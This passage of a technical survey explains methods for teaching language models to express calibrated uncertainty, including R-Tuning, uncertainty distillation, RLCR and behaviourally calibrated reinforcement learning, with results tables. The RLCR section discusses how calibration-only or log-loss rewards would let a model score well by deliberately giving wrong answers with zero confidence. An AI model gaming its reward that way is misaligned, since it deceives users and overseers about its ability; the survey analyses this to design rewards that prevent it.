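Training a model to copy human doubt doesn't solve the problem, because people and models find different things hard. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at multiplying three small numbers. The paper therefore based its training targets on GPT-3's own accuracy.

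### Targets from graded answers

Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each of about a hundred narrow types of arithmetic problem. If it got 61 of the 100 right, the target confidence for every answer of that type was 61%. This is crude, because an easy problem like 10 × 10 gets a low target confidence if GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than a readout based on the answer's log-probability (0.374). But stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The model was underconfident because these questions were much easier for it than the ones it had trained on. On multiplication and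 division, its stated confidence scored worse than the log-probability, at 0.155 against 0.104. The experiment showed that a model could learn to express its own uncertainty in words, but that its stated confidence could become less accurate when the questions changed.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, November 2023) moved from arithmetic to general knowledge and used a simpler label. The model first answered every training question once. Each training target then contained the correct answer, a question about whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. To measure the trained model's confidence in its answer to a new question, the software adds the question about sureness and the words "I am" after the answer, then takes the probability that the next word is "sure".

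Although each label is only a yes or a no, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the probability of "sure" should approach the model's chance of being right. Lucky guesses therefore do little harm. If the model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions, it will guess about a quarter of them correctly, so about a quarter of the examples will end in "sure" and the probability of "sure" should settle near 25%.

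The design has a less obvious weakness. In the training examples, the answer before the ending is always correct, even where the model would have got it wrong. The model could therefore learn to write "unsure" when it assigns that answer a low probability. In use, the model generates the answer itself and will seldom assign it a low probability, so it might not write "unsure" even when the answer is wrong.

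Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three early open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but also rises with accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the largest model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The two smaller models gained less than a point. On factual questions from subject areas outside the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

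The R-Tuned models also refused 87 to 99% of questions that rested on false premises or invented concepts, compared with 1 to 35% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. But these test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Grading answers costs money, particularly where only experts can do it. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, with smaller gains after about 5,000. The experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The original model gives the answer, and an adapted copy judges whether it is correct, so the training can't make the answers worse.

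The judge came in three versions. The one that took the least compute was a small classifier whose input was the frozen model's internal activations. The other two used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. One of these also gave the model the task as a yes-or-no question. The classifier beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but beating them on free-text answers required LoRA. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716.

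Kapoor and colleagues also tested what such a judge learns. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that the judge could learn only which questions the model tends to fail. This judge did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so a judge trained on real answers seems to assess both the difficulty of the question and the answer. The judge can also be a different model. Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 did, though the labels still have to record which answers Llama 2 got right.

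Later researchers built on R-Tuning. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) added pairs of better and worse replies to its "I don't know" dataset for preference training. In 2025, Runchuan Zhu and colleagues used the model's gradients to choose and weight the training examples. Others tried to train models without an answer key.

### Targets from the model's own confidence

R-Tuning already had a variant that marked questions as "unsure" when ten sampled answers disagreed. It had a higher average precision than the graded version in eight of twelve comparisons. But its targets contained the right answers, so it still needed an answer key.

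In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) removed it completely. Their confidence signal is the mean log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer, computed once before any training. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86.

They trained each model with LoRA under four conditions:

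- **Ordinary fine-tuning:** the target is the model's own answer to every question.
- **Training with labels:** as in R-Tuning, an answer key decides which questions the model got wrong, and their targets become "I'm not sure."
- **Training on confidence:** the questions with the lowest mean log-probability get "I'm not sure." as their target, and the rest keep the model's own answer.
- **Extra drilling:** the low-confidence questions keep an answer as their target but count for more in the loss.

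The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. The development and test sets had 700 questions each and shared no people, places or other entities. A larger Gemma model, from neither of the two families under test, graded the answers. For each model, the researchers chose the confidence cut-off so that coverage roughly matched that of the version trained with labels.

| Model | Error rate among answers, original | Trained with labels | Trained on confidence | Coverage, trained on confidence | Right answers kept |
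|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 37% |

The last column shows what is lost in exchange for the lower error rates, and it follows from the other columns if the original models answer nearly everything. Out of 1,000 questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B would get 555 right and 445 wrong. After training on confidence, it answers 380, with about 318 right and 62 wrong. That is 86% fewer errors but also 43% fewer right answers. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the trained model scores higher than the original only when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points. For the Qwen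 models, the break-even penalty is lower, between about 0.25 and 0.5 points, because they originally made more errors. But two of them now answer fewer than one question in ten.

Ordinary fine-tuning changed error rates by at most about four points. In a smaller test on 250 questions, extra drilling did not change them, so the improvement comes from abstaining.

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between training with labels and training on confidence for any of the six models. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The error rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is based on about 266 answers, which leaves a margin of four or five percentage points either way. The team also trained each version only once, and the remaining differences in coverage slightly favoured the confidence method. Training on confidence needs no grading, so it can be useful even if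 it doesn't perform better than training with labels.

A developer could also skip the training and apply a cut-off to the original model's log-probabilities. Asaria and colleagues mention this option but don't compare it with their trained models. With training, nobody needs to compute or inspect probabilities when the model is in use, but changing the balance between errors and abstentions means training again.

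### Confident errors

When a model is confident but wrong, training on confidence reinforces the mistake, because the wrong answer passes the cut-off and becomes a training target. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 as the capital of Australia. The target is then "Sydney", the gradient on that token is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and training raises its probability further.

Asaria and colleagues consider this the main limit of their method. They report that 36% of all questions got confidently wrong answers, but this can't refer to the results in the table, where Llama-3.1-8B gets only about 6% of all questions wrong. They also report seven useful abstentions for every wasted one, but in those results the method removed 383 errors and lost 237 right answers, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

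An answer key catches confident errors in the training data and changes the target from "Sydney" to "I'm not sure." It is less clear whether this helps with new questions. If the model's internal activity looks the same when it is confidently wrong as when it is right, it can learn to express uncertainty only on the questions it was trained on, such as the one about Australia. That would explain why labels made so little difference in the table, though 700 test questions are too few to be sure.

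### Confidence phrases from sampled answers

Labels can also reduce overconfidence by correcting the confidence scale. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) combines graded answers with sampling to teach a model to attach one of five phrases to each answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

The developer samples 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, groups the ones that agree and records each group's share. The developer then checks the answers against an answer key and fits a rising curve that converts a share into a probability of being right. Suppose "Canberra" accounts for 60 of the 100 answers, and answers with that share are right only 45% of the time. The curve gives 0.45, which falls in the middle fifth of the scale, so the training target is "Canberra" with "medium confidence". Like the calibration curves described earlier, this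 one corrects the scale but can't show which of the confident answers are wrong. The developer does this sampling only once, and the trained model needs only a few extra tokens per answer.

Hager and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B with two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. The phrases separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for grouping 20 sampled answers at the time of use and 0.54 to 0.59 for asking the model without this training for its confidence. With this last method, Llama's answers on SocialIQA were right 68.4% of the time in its lowest confidence group and 65.1% in its highest.

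The training can reduce accuracy. Llama got 53.2% of the MMLU questions right after uncertainty distillation, compared with 61.3% when the researchers only asked it to add a confidence report. One possible cause is that the model has to be trained on wrong answers to learn when to say "very low confidence", and the loss makes those answers more probable too. In a smaller model, raising the number of wrong answers per training question from none to three increased the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem by training the model only on the verdict, not on the answers.

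The 20,000 questions should also be new to the model, or its sampled answers will make it look better informed than it is. When a model had already trained on such questions, uncertainty distillation still worked, but slightly less well than ordinary token probabilities. This requirement is hard to check, because few developers can be sure what a large pretraining corpus contains.

### What new facts do to old ones

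Ordinary fine-tuning data don't distinguish between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues measured the consequences with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question 170 times, with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. In their question set, 36% of the facts were unknown.

When they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, it learned the known ones quickly and the unknown ones slowly. For the first five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned so few of them. Later it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

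accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, U is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percent. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four points. The drop was much larger when every training fact was unknown. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had originally known well, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

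Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Without this change, the model answered every question, and 57% of its answers were wrong even when training stopped at the best point. With it, the model answered 58.7% of questions, and 38.2% of those answers were wrong. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Further training no longer raised the error rate, but it reduced the share of questions answered to 55.6%. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models took these findings into account by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the models already knew.

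Gekhman and colleagues thought the likely cause was that the model learns a habit of answering without grounds. The damage spread to unrelated kinds of question, which fits that view. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for another cause, that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After training on a million of these facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names looked real and by at most 4 when they were codes. Both kinds of example train the model to answer questions about places it has never heard of, so if learning to bluff were the only cause, the two drops should have been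 about equal. In tests with 10,000 facts, names made partly of code caused an intermediate drop, and the model forgot more when its internal representations of the invented names were more similar to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each place has a vector k, its internal representation, and each country has an output vector u. Learning that a new place is in country a changes the score of country y for an old place by

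η × ⟨u(y), u(a) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(new), k(old)⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. A random code has little in common with Milan, so the last factor is small.

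The developer determines which facts the model knows before training starts. If training then makes the model forget some of them, the targets for when to answer or abstain no longer match what it knows. R-Tuning runs this risk because it trains on the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, although a single pass through the data limits the damage. Replacing those answers with "I don't know", or training on the model's own answers, adds no new facts.

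Kaplan and colleagues offer two remedies for cases where the data do contain new facts. The first is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the rest. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. It still correctly answered 93.1% of the known questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The second is self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. The model trained this way learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on known ones fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

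Both remedies also worked with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. These experiments measured forgetting in models that always answered, so they don't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches models to bluff on questions whose answers they never learned, as Kang's results suggest.

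### Tracing abstention to single examples

General instruction data can contain a few examples that teach abstention and many that discourage it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find these examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They measured behaviour as the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 questions, most of which nobody can answer or rest on a false premise.

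They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples for each of four models. In one example that appeared to encourage abstention, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant explained that it couldn't provide a fictional character's number. In one that appeared to discourage abstention, the user asked whether two obscure pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the assistant confidently compared them.

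The researchers then changed the 1,600 examples at either end of the ranking and retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their replies with admissions of ignorance worked far better. This makes sense because deleting a confident reply doesn't show the model what it should have said. The influence scores also estimate only the effects of tiny changes in weight, and deleting an example is a large change.

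Each cell in the table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, followed by the share of its abstentions that were justified.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random replies rewritten | 1,600 most discouraging replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4%, 66.3% | 38.5%, 66.3% | 49.0%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5%, 74.6% | 47.6%, 67.2% | 63.2%, 63.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0%, 72.5% | 47.5%, 72.3% | 49.3%, 71.7% |
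| OLMo2-7B | 46.9%, 77.0% | 50.2%, 72.7% | 63.3%, 67.7% |

For Gemma, rewriting the examples that seemed to encourage abstention worked better, raising the first figure to 62.8%. Rewriting randomly chosen examples did much less, so the choice of examples matters. Rewriting just 2.5% of the data made three of the four models abstain on 14 to 16 more of every hundred unanswerable questions.

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. Luo and colleagues drew the new replies from 80 stock admissions of ignorance and didn't match them to what each model knew, so some of the rewritten examples may have taught models to express doubt about things they knew. Still, abstention rose mainly on unanswerable questions and questions with false premises, and much less on questions that were subjective or left out necessary details.

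Influence scores take a lot of compute to calculate for large models, but the scores from OLMo2-1B also identified useful examples for the other three. A developer could therefore use a small model to find the examples and rewrite them for a larger one, although the size of the effect varied across models.

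## Rewarding accurate confidence reports

Fine-tuning needs a written target for every training question, but reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model can therefore write its own answer, add a confidence report (its stated probability of being right) and receive a reward that depends on both. A model trained this way always gives its best answer instead of abstaining, and the user or software decides whether the reported confidence is high enough.

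### Why rewarding correctness alone leaves the report untrained

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also reports its confidence, the reward is the same whether it reports 10% or 99%, so on average training pushes the reported confidence neither up nor down.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% of the test questions right. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these figures, so the trained model evidently came close to reporting 100% every time.

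### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence report.

| Confidence report | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if the answer is 60% likely to be right |
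|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains 0.24 points if the answer is right and loses 0.56 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is largest when q equals p, so the best report is the answer's true probability of being right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

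The second half of this result matters because other rewards can favour deliberate mistakes. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, by Tianyang Xu and colleagues (2024) and Paul Stangel and colleagues (2025), allowed this strategy because they rewarded only calibration. Under RLCR, the strategy earns 0 points, which is less than an honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average.

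Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would again let the model score higher in some cases by deliberately answering wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19 points, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake. The deliberate mistake would score better on average whenever the model's best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its penalty is bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. For the Brier penalty, one point is just enough. Log loss is unbounded, so no finite reward for correctness would remove the problem completely.

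The proof shows which outputs get the highest reward, but not that training will find them. The formula also implies that improving at hard questions adds little reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average RLCR reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward.

### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third.

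For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, each with reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence report. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes responses more probable if they score above the average for that question and less probable if they score below it.

The first two figures in each row are for the training domain. The last two are averages over other datasets, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

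| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| The same, plus a confidence classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
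| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, fine-tuning then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR lowered accuracy in the training domain only slightly, if at all, and made the confidence reports far better calibrated. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on graded answers. It nearly doubles the size of the system but did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions.

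RLCR did less well at separating right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. On HotpotQA it reached 0.69, below the 0.72 from averaging the token probabilities of the other model's answers. Fine-tuning first on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis raised the mathematics AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 7 points, perhaps because the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

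MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. The reduction was that large on HotpotQA, but only about half on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an error of 0.21 is still high. They also found that the model could report high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, with the reported confidences adding up to more than 100%.

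The reward accounts for more of the improvement than the written analysis does. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Letting the user set the threshold

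A developer could also tell the model which answer threshold to apply and reward it for following it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this first with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They put a random threshold t in each training prompt and set the matching penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) points. The model didn't learn to follow the threshold. It abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer.

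They then had the model answer every question and report its confidence, and had software withhold the answer if the reported confidence was below the user's threshold t. To derive a reward, they rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1, which gives the same threshold without enormous penalties, and averaged the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the model reports q, the software shows the answer at every threshold below q and withholds it at every threshold above, so the average is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

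This is exactly the RLCR reward. For a report of 0.9, it gives 0.99 if the answer is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong, as in the earlier table. The RLCR reward can therefore be interpreted as the average score across users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other assumptions about users give other rewards. If most users want either every answer or only near-certain ones, the reward resembles log loss with a limit on the penalty.

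Wu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They compared it with leading models of 2025, which they only prompted to report their confidence. The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy and gain figures.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
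| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 2.61 |

The claim that a 4-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5 is based on the gain. To compute it, Wu and colleagues average the numbers of right and wrong answers over all thresholds, divide the ratio of right to wrong by the same ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. An answer reported with confidence q is given at a fraction q of the thresholds, so the gain equals the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. The small model was on average 2.2 times as confident when right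 as when wrong, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-5.

The gain thus compares each model with itself and doesn't measure how much the model knows. GPT-5 still gives far more right answers per wrong answer than the trained model and is about as well calibrated. The trained model overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro on that ratio, although it solves far fewer problems. The fairest comparison is with the same 4B model trained for correctness, which has similar accuracy but reports its confidence much less accurately.

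Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics but also tested it on SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of the ability to tell right from wrong answers carried over to factual questions. They describe its calibration error of 0.46 as on par with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok 4 (0.31). Since the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, an error of 0.46 means it reported roughly 50% confidence on average, which would badly mislead a user.

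They also tried reading confidence from the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward. Its calibration error was only 0.06 on BeyondAIME but 0.67 on SimpleQA, so the written reports transferred better.

### Flagging single steps

A user may want to know which step of a long solution is doubtful. Wu and colleagues had the model attach a confidence report and a short explanation to each step of its final solution. Software then highlights steps whose reported confidence is below the user's threshold. It doesn't delete them, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

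Grading every step would be expensive, so the reward uses only the final answer and combines the step reports into one number. Multiplying the reports can give a wrong solution a suitably low number even when each step looks fairly safe. For example, ten steps at 80% confidence each give 11%. Taking the minimum instead forces the model to give at least one step a low report.

When GPT-5 judged individual steps, the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.79 and the product 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had a much lower calibration error, 0.13 against 0.26, but mainly because 89% of its steps were right and it reported high confidence in nearly all of them. The critic was no use at the step level because its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it.

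### During the reasoning or after the answer

A confidence report written after the answer comes too late to change it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares such reports with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. Software can respond to the marker by searching for documents before the model answers.

For confidence reports given after the answer, they used the same reward as RLCR. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate comparison, the share of wrong answers reported with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Rescaling the original model's reports with a single temperature only reduced that share to 69.4%. Fine-tuning on target confidences reduced it to 7.3% but also lowered accuracy.

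A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore gave a higher expected reward when the answer was less than 57% likely to be right. A further penalty applied if the model wrote the marker more than twice.

Accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because the trained model completed the required answer line more often, not because it reasoned better. The original model completed that line in 58.9% of its responses, while the trained one almost always did. Among completed responses, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after. The marker did become a better warning, appearing in 58.7% of wrong responses after training, up from 38.0%.

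Guo and colleagues then tested each signal as a way to decide when to search for documents, using 2,500 questions from five datasets. Confidence reports led to 41.6% correct answers with searches on 48% of questions, while the marker led to 40.9% with searches on 61%. The original model answered 25.9% correctly without searching and only 28.4% when it searched every time, partly because irrelevant documents can mislead a model on questions it could already answer. The marker lets software intervene sooner, since the confidence report comes after the answer.

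### Confidence targets from the model's own samples

All these methods reward each confidence report based on whether a single answer was right or wrong, which is a noisy guide to a probability. The noise averages out over enough questions, but training may stop before then. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with a smoother target that they compute before training.

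The method samples several answers to each question and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. It calculates an entropy from the similarities between these vectors. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 10 if ten answers have nothing in common. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, then converts the entropy into a probability of error. Fitting the curve requires some graded answers, so the method still needs an answer key.

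Next, the model receives a question with an answer already written, reasons about it and states u, the probability that the answer is wrong. If the target is u*, the reward is 1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|), so getting closer than 0.05 doesn't increase the reward. The training changes only a LoRA adapter, which the developer can switch on after the model has answered, so the answers stay the same.

Jenane and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

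| Method | Trivia and search questions (training domain) | School arithmetic (new domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason about uncertainty | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.22, 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16, 0.83 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07, 0.82 | 0.03, 0.67 |

The smoother target mainly improved the scale of the confidence reports, and training with the Brier reward separated right from wrong answers just as well. A perfectly trained model would also be calibrated under the Brier reward, so a calibration error of 0.16 suggests that training had not reached the optimum. The test covers only one model.

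The entropy-based target depends only on the question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same target. Like semantic entropy, it also misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, so Jenane and colleagues' reward trains the model to be confident in them. A Brier reward would penalize that confidence.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, pursue a different goal, which they call faithful calibration. A model's reported confidence should match how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. For example, a model that answers "Sydney" in nine samples out of ten should report 90% confidence in that answer. Their reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration, but faithfulness is the main aim.

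Their addition to ordinary reinforcement learning is a second layer of self-assessment. The model attaches a confidence report to each sentence and then predicts what share of those reports are faithful. If the prediction is F and the true share is G, the accuracy of the self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

GRPO reinforces a response more strongly the further its reward exceeds the group average. When a response is more faithful than average, Liu and colleagues multiply the faithfulness part of that excess by 1 + Z. Suppose the faithfulness part is 0.2 and 80% of the reports are faithful. A correct prediction of 80% doubles it to 0.4, while a prediction of 30% raises it to 0.35. Even a poor prediction leaves Z fairly high, so the rule also gives faithfulness nearly double weight whenever a response is more faithful than average. This extra weight might explain part of the rule's effect.

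The model also rates how faithfully it expressed its uncertainty on each PopQA question, and the researchers train on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.54 over ten datasets before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 with the added self-assessment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt, reached 0.70. But a more faithful model is not always better calibrated to the facts. Llama's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.33 before training, 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.26 with the self-assessment.

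In a separate step, another language model rewrites the numbers as phrases suited to the reader, so a developer can change the style without retraining. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 to 0.83 after the rewriting.

### Scoring a long text by what a reader learns from it

A biography or medical summary makes many claims, and a single confidence report can't cover them all. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) found a way to score the whole text. A text is linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

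Suppose the model writes a paragraph about Australia, and a reader then has to name the capital. If the model writes that the capital is probably Canberra, with a 60% chance, but might be Sydney, the reader gives Canberra a probability of 0.6. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives the true answer, which is −0.51. If the model writes that the capital is Sydney and the reader gives Canberra only 1%, the reward is −4.6. The log score is safe here because it depends on the probability of the true answer, which a deliberately wrong text can only lower. In RLCR, the log score would reward sabotage because it scores the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose.

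Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, which rarely expressed doubt in long texts. They sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reader's score as the reward. Human readers would have been too slow, so one small model extracted the possible answers from each text and another assigned them probabilities.

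In tests with human and simulated readers, the forecasts were much better calibrated than those based on texts from a model trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew. The training used trivia questions, but the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies of 500 people. In one biography, the model stated 75% confidence that the racing engineer Rory Byrne had worked as a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. Band and colleagues note that part of the higher accuracy in biographies comes from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

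### Choosing a cut-off for deployment

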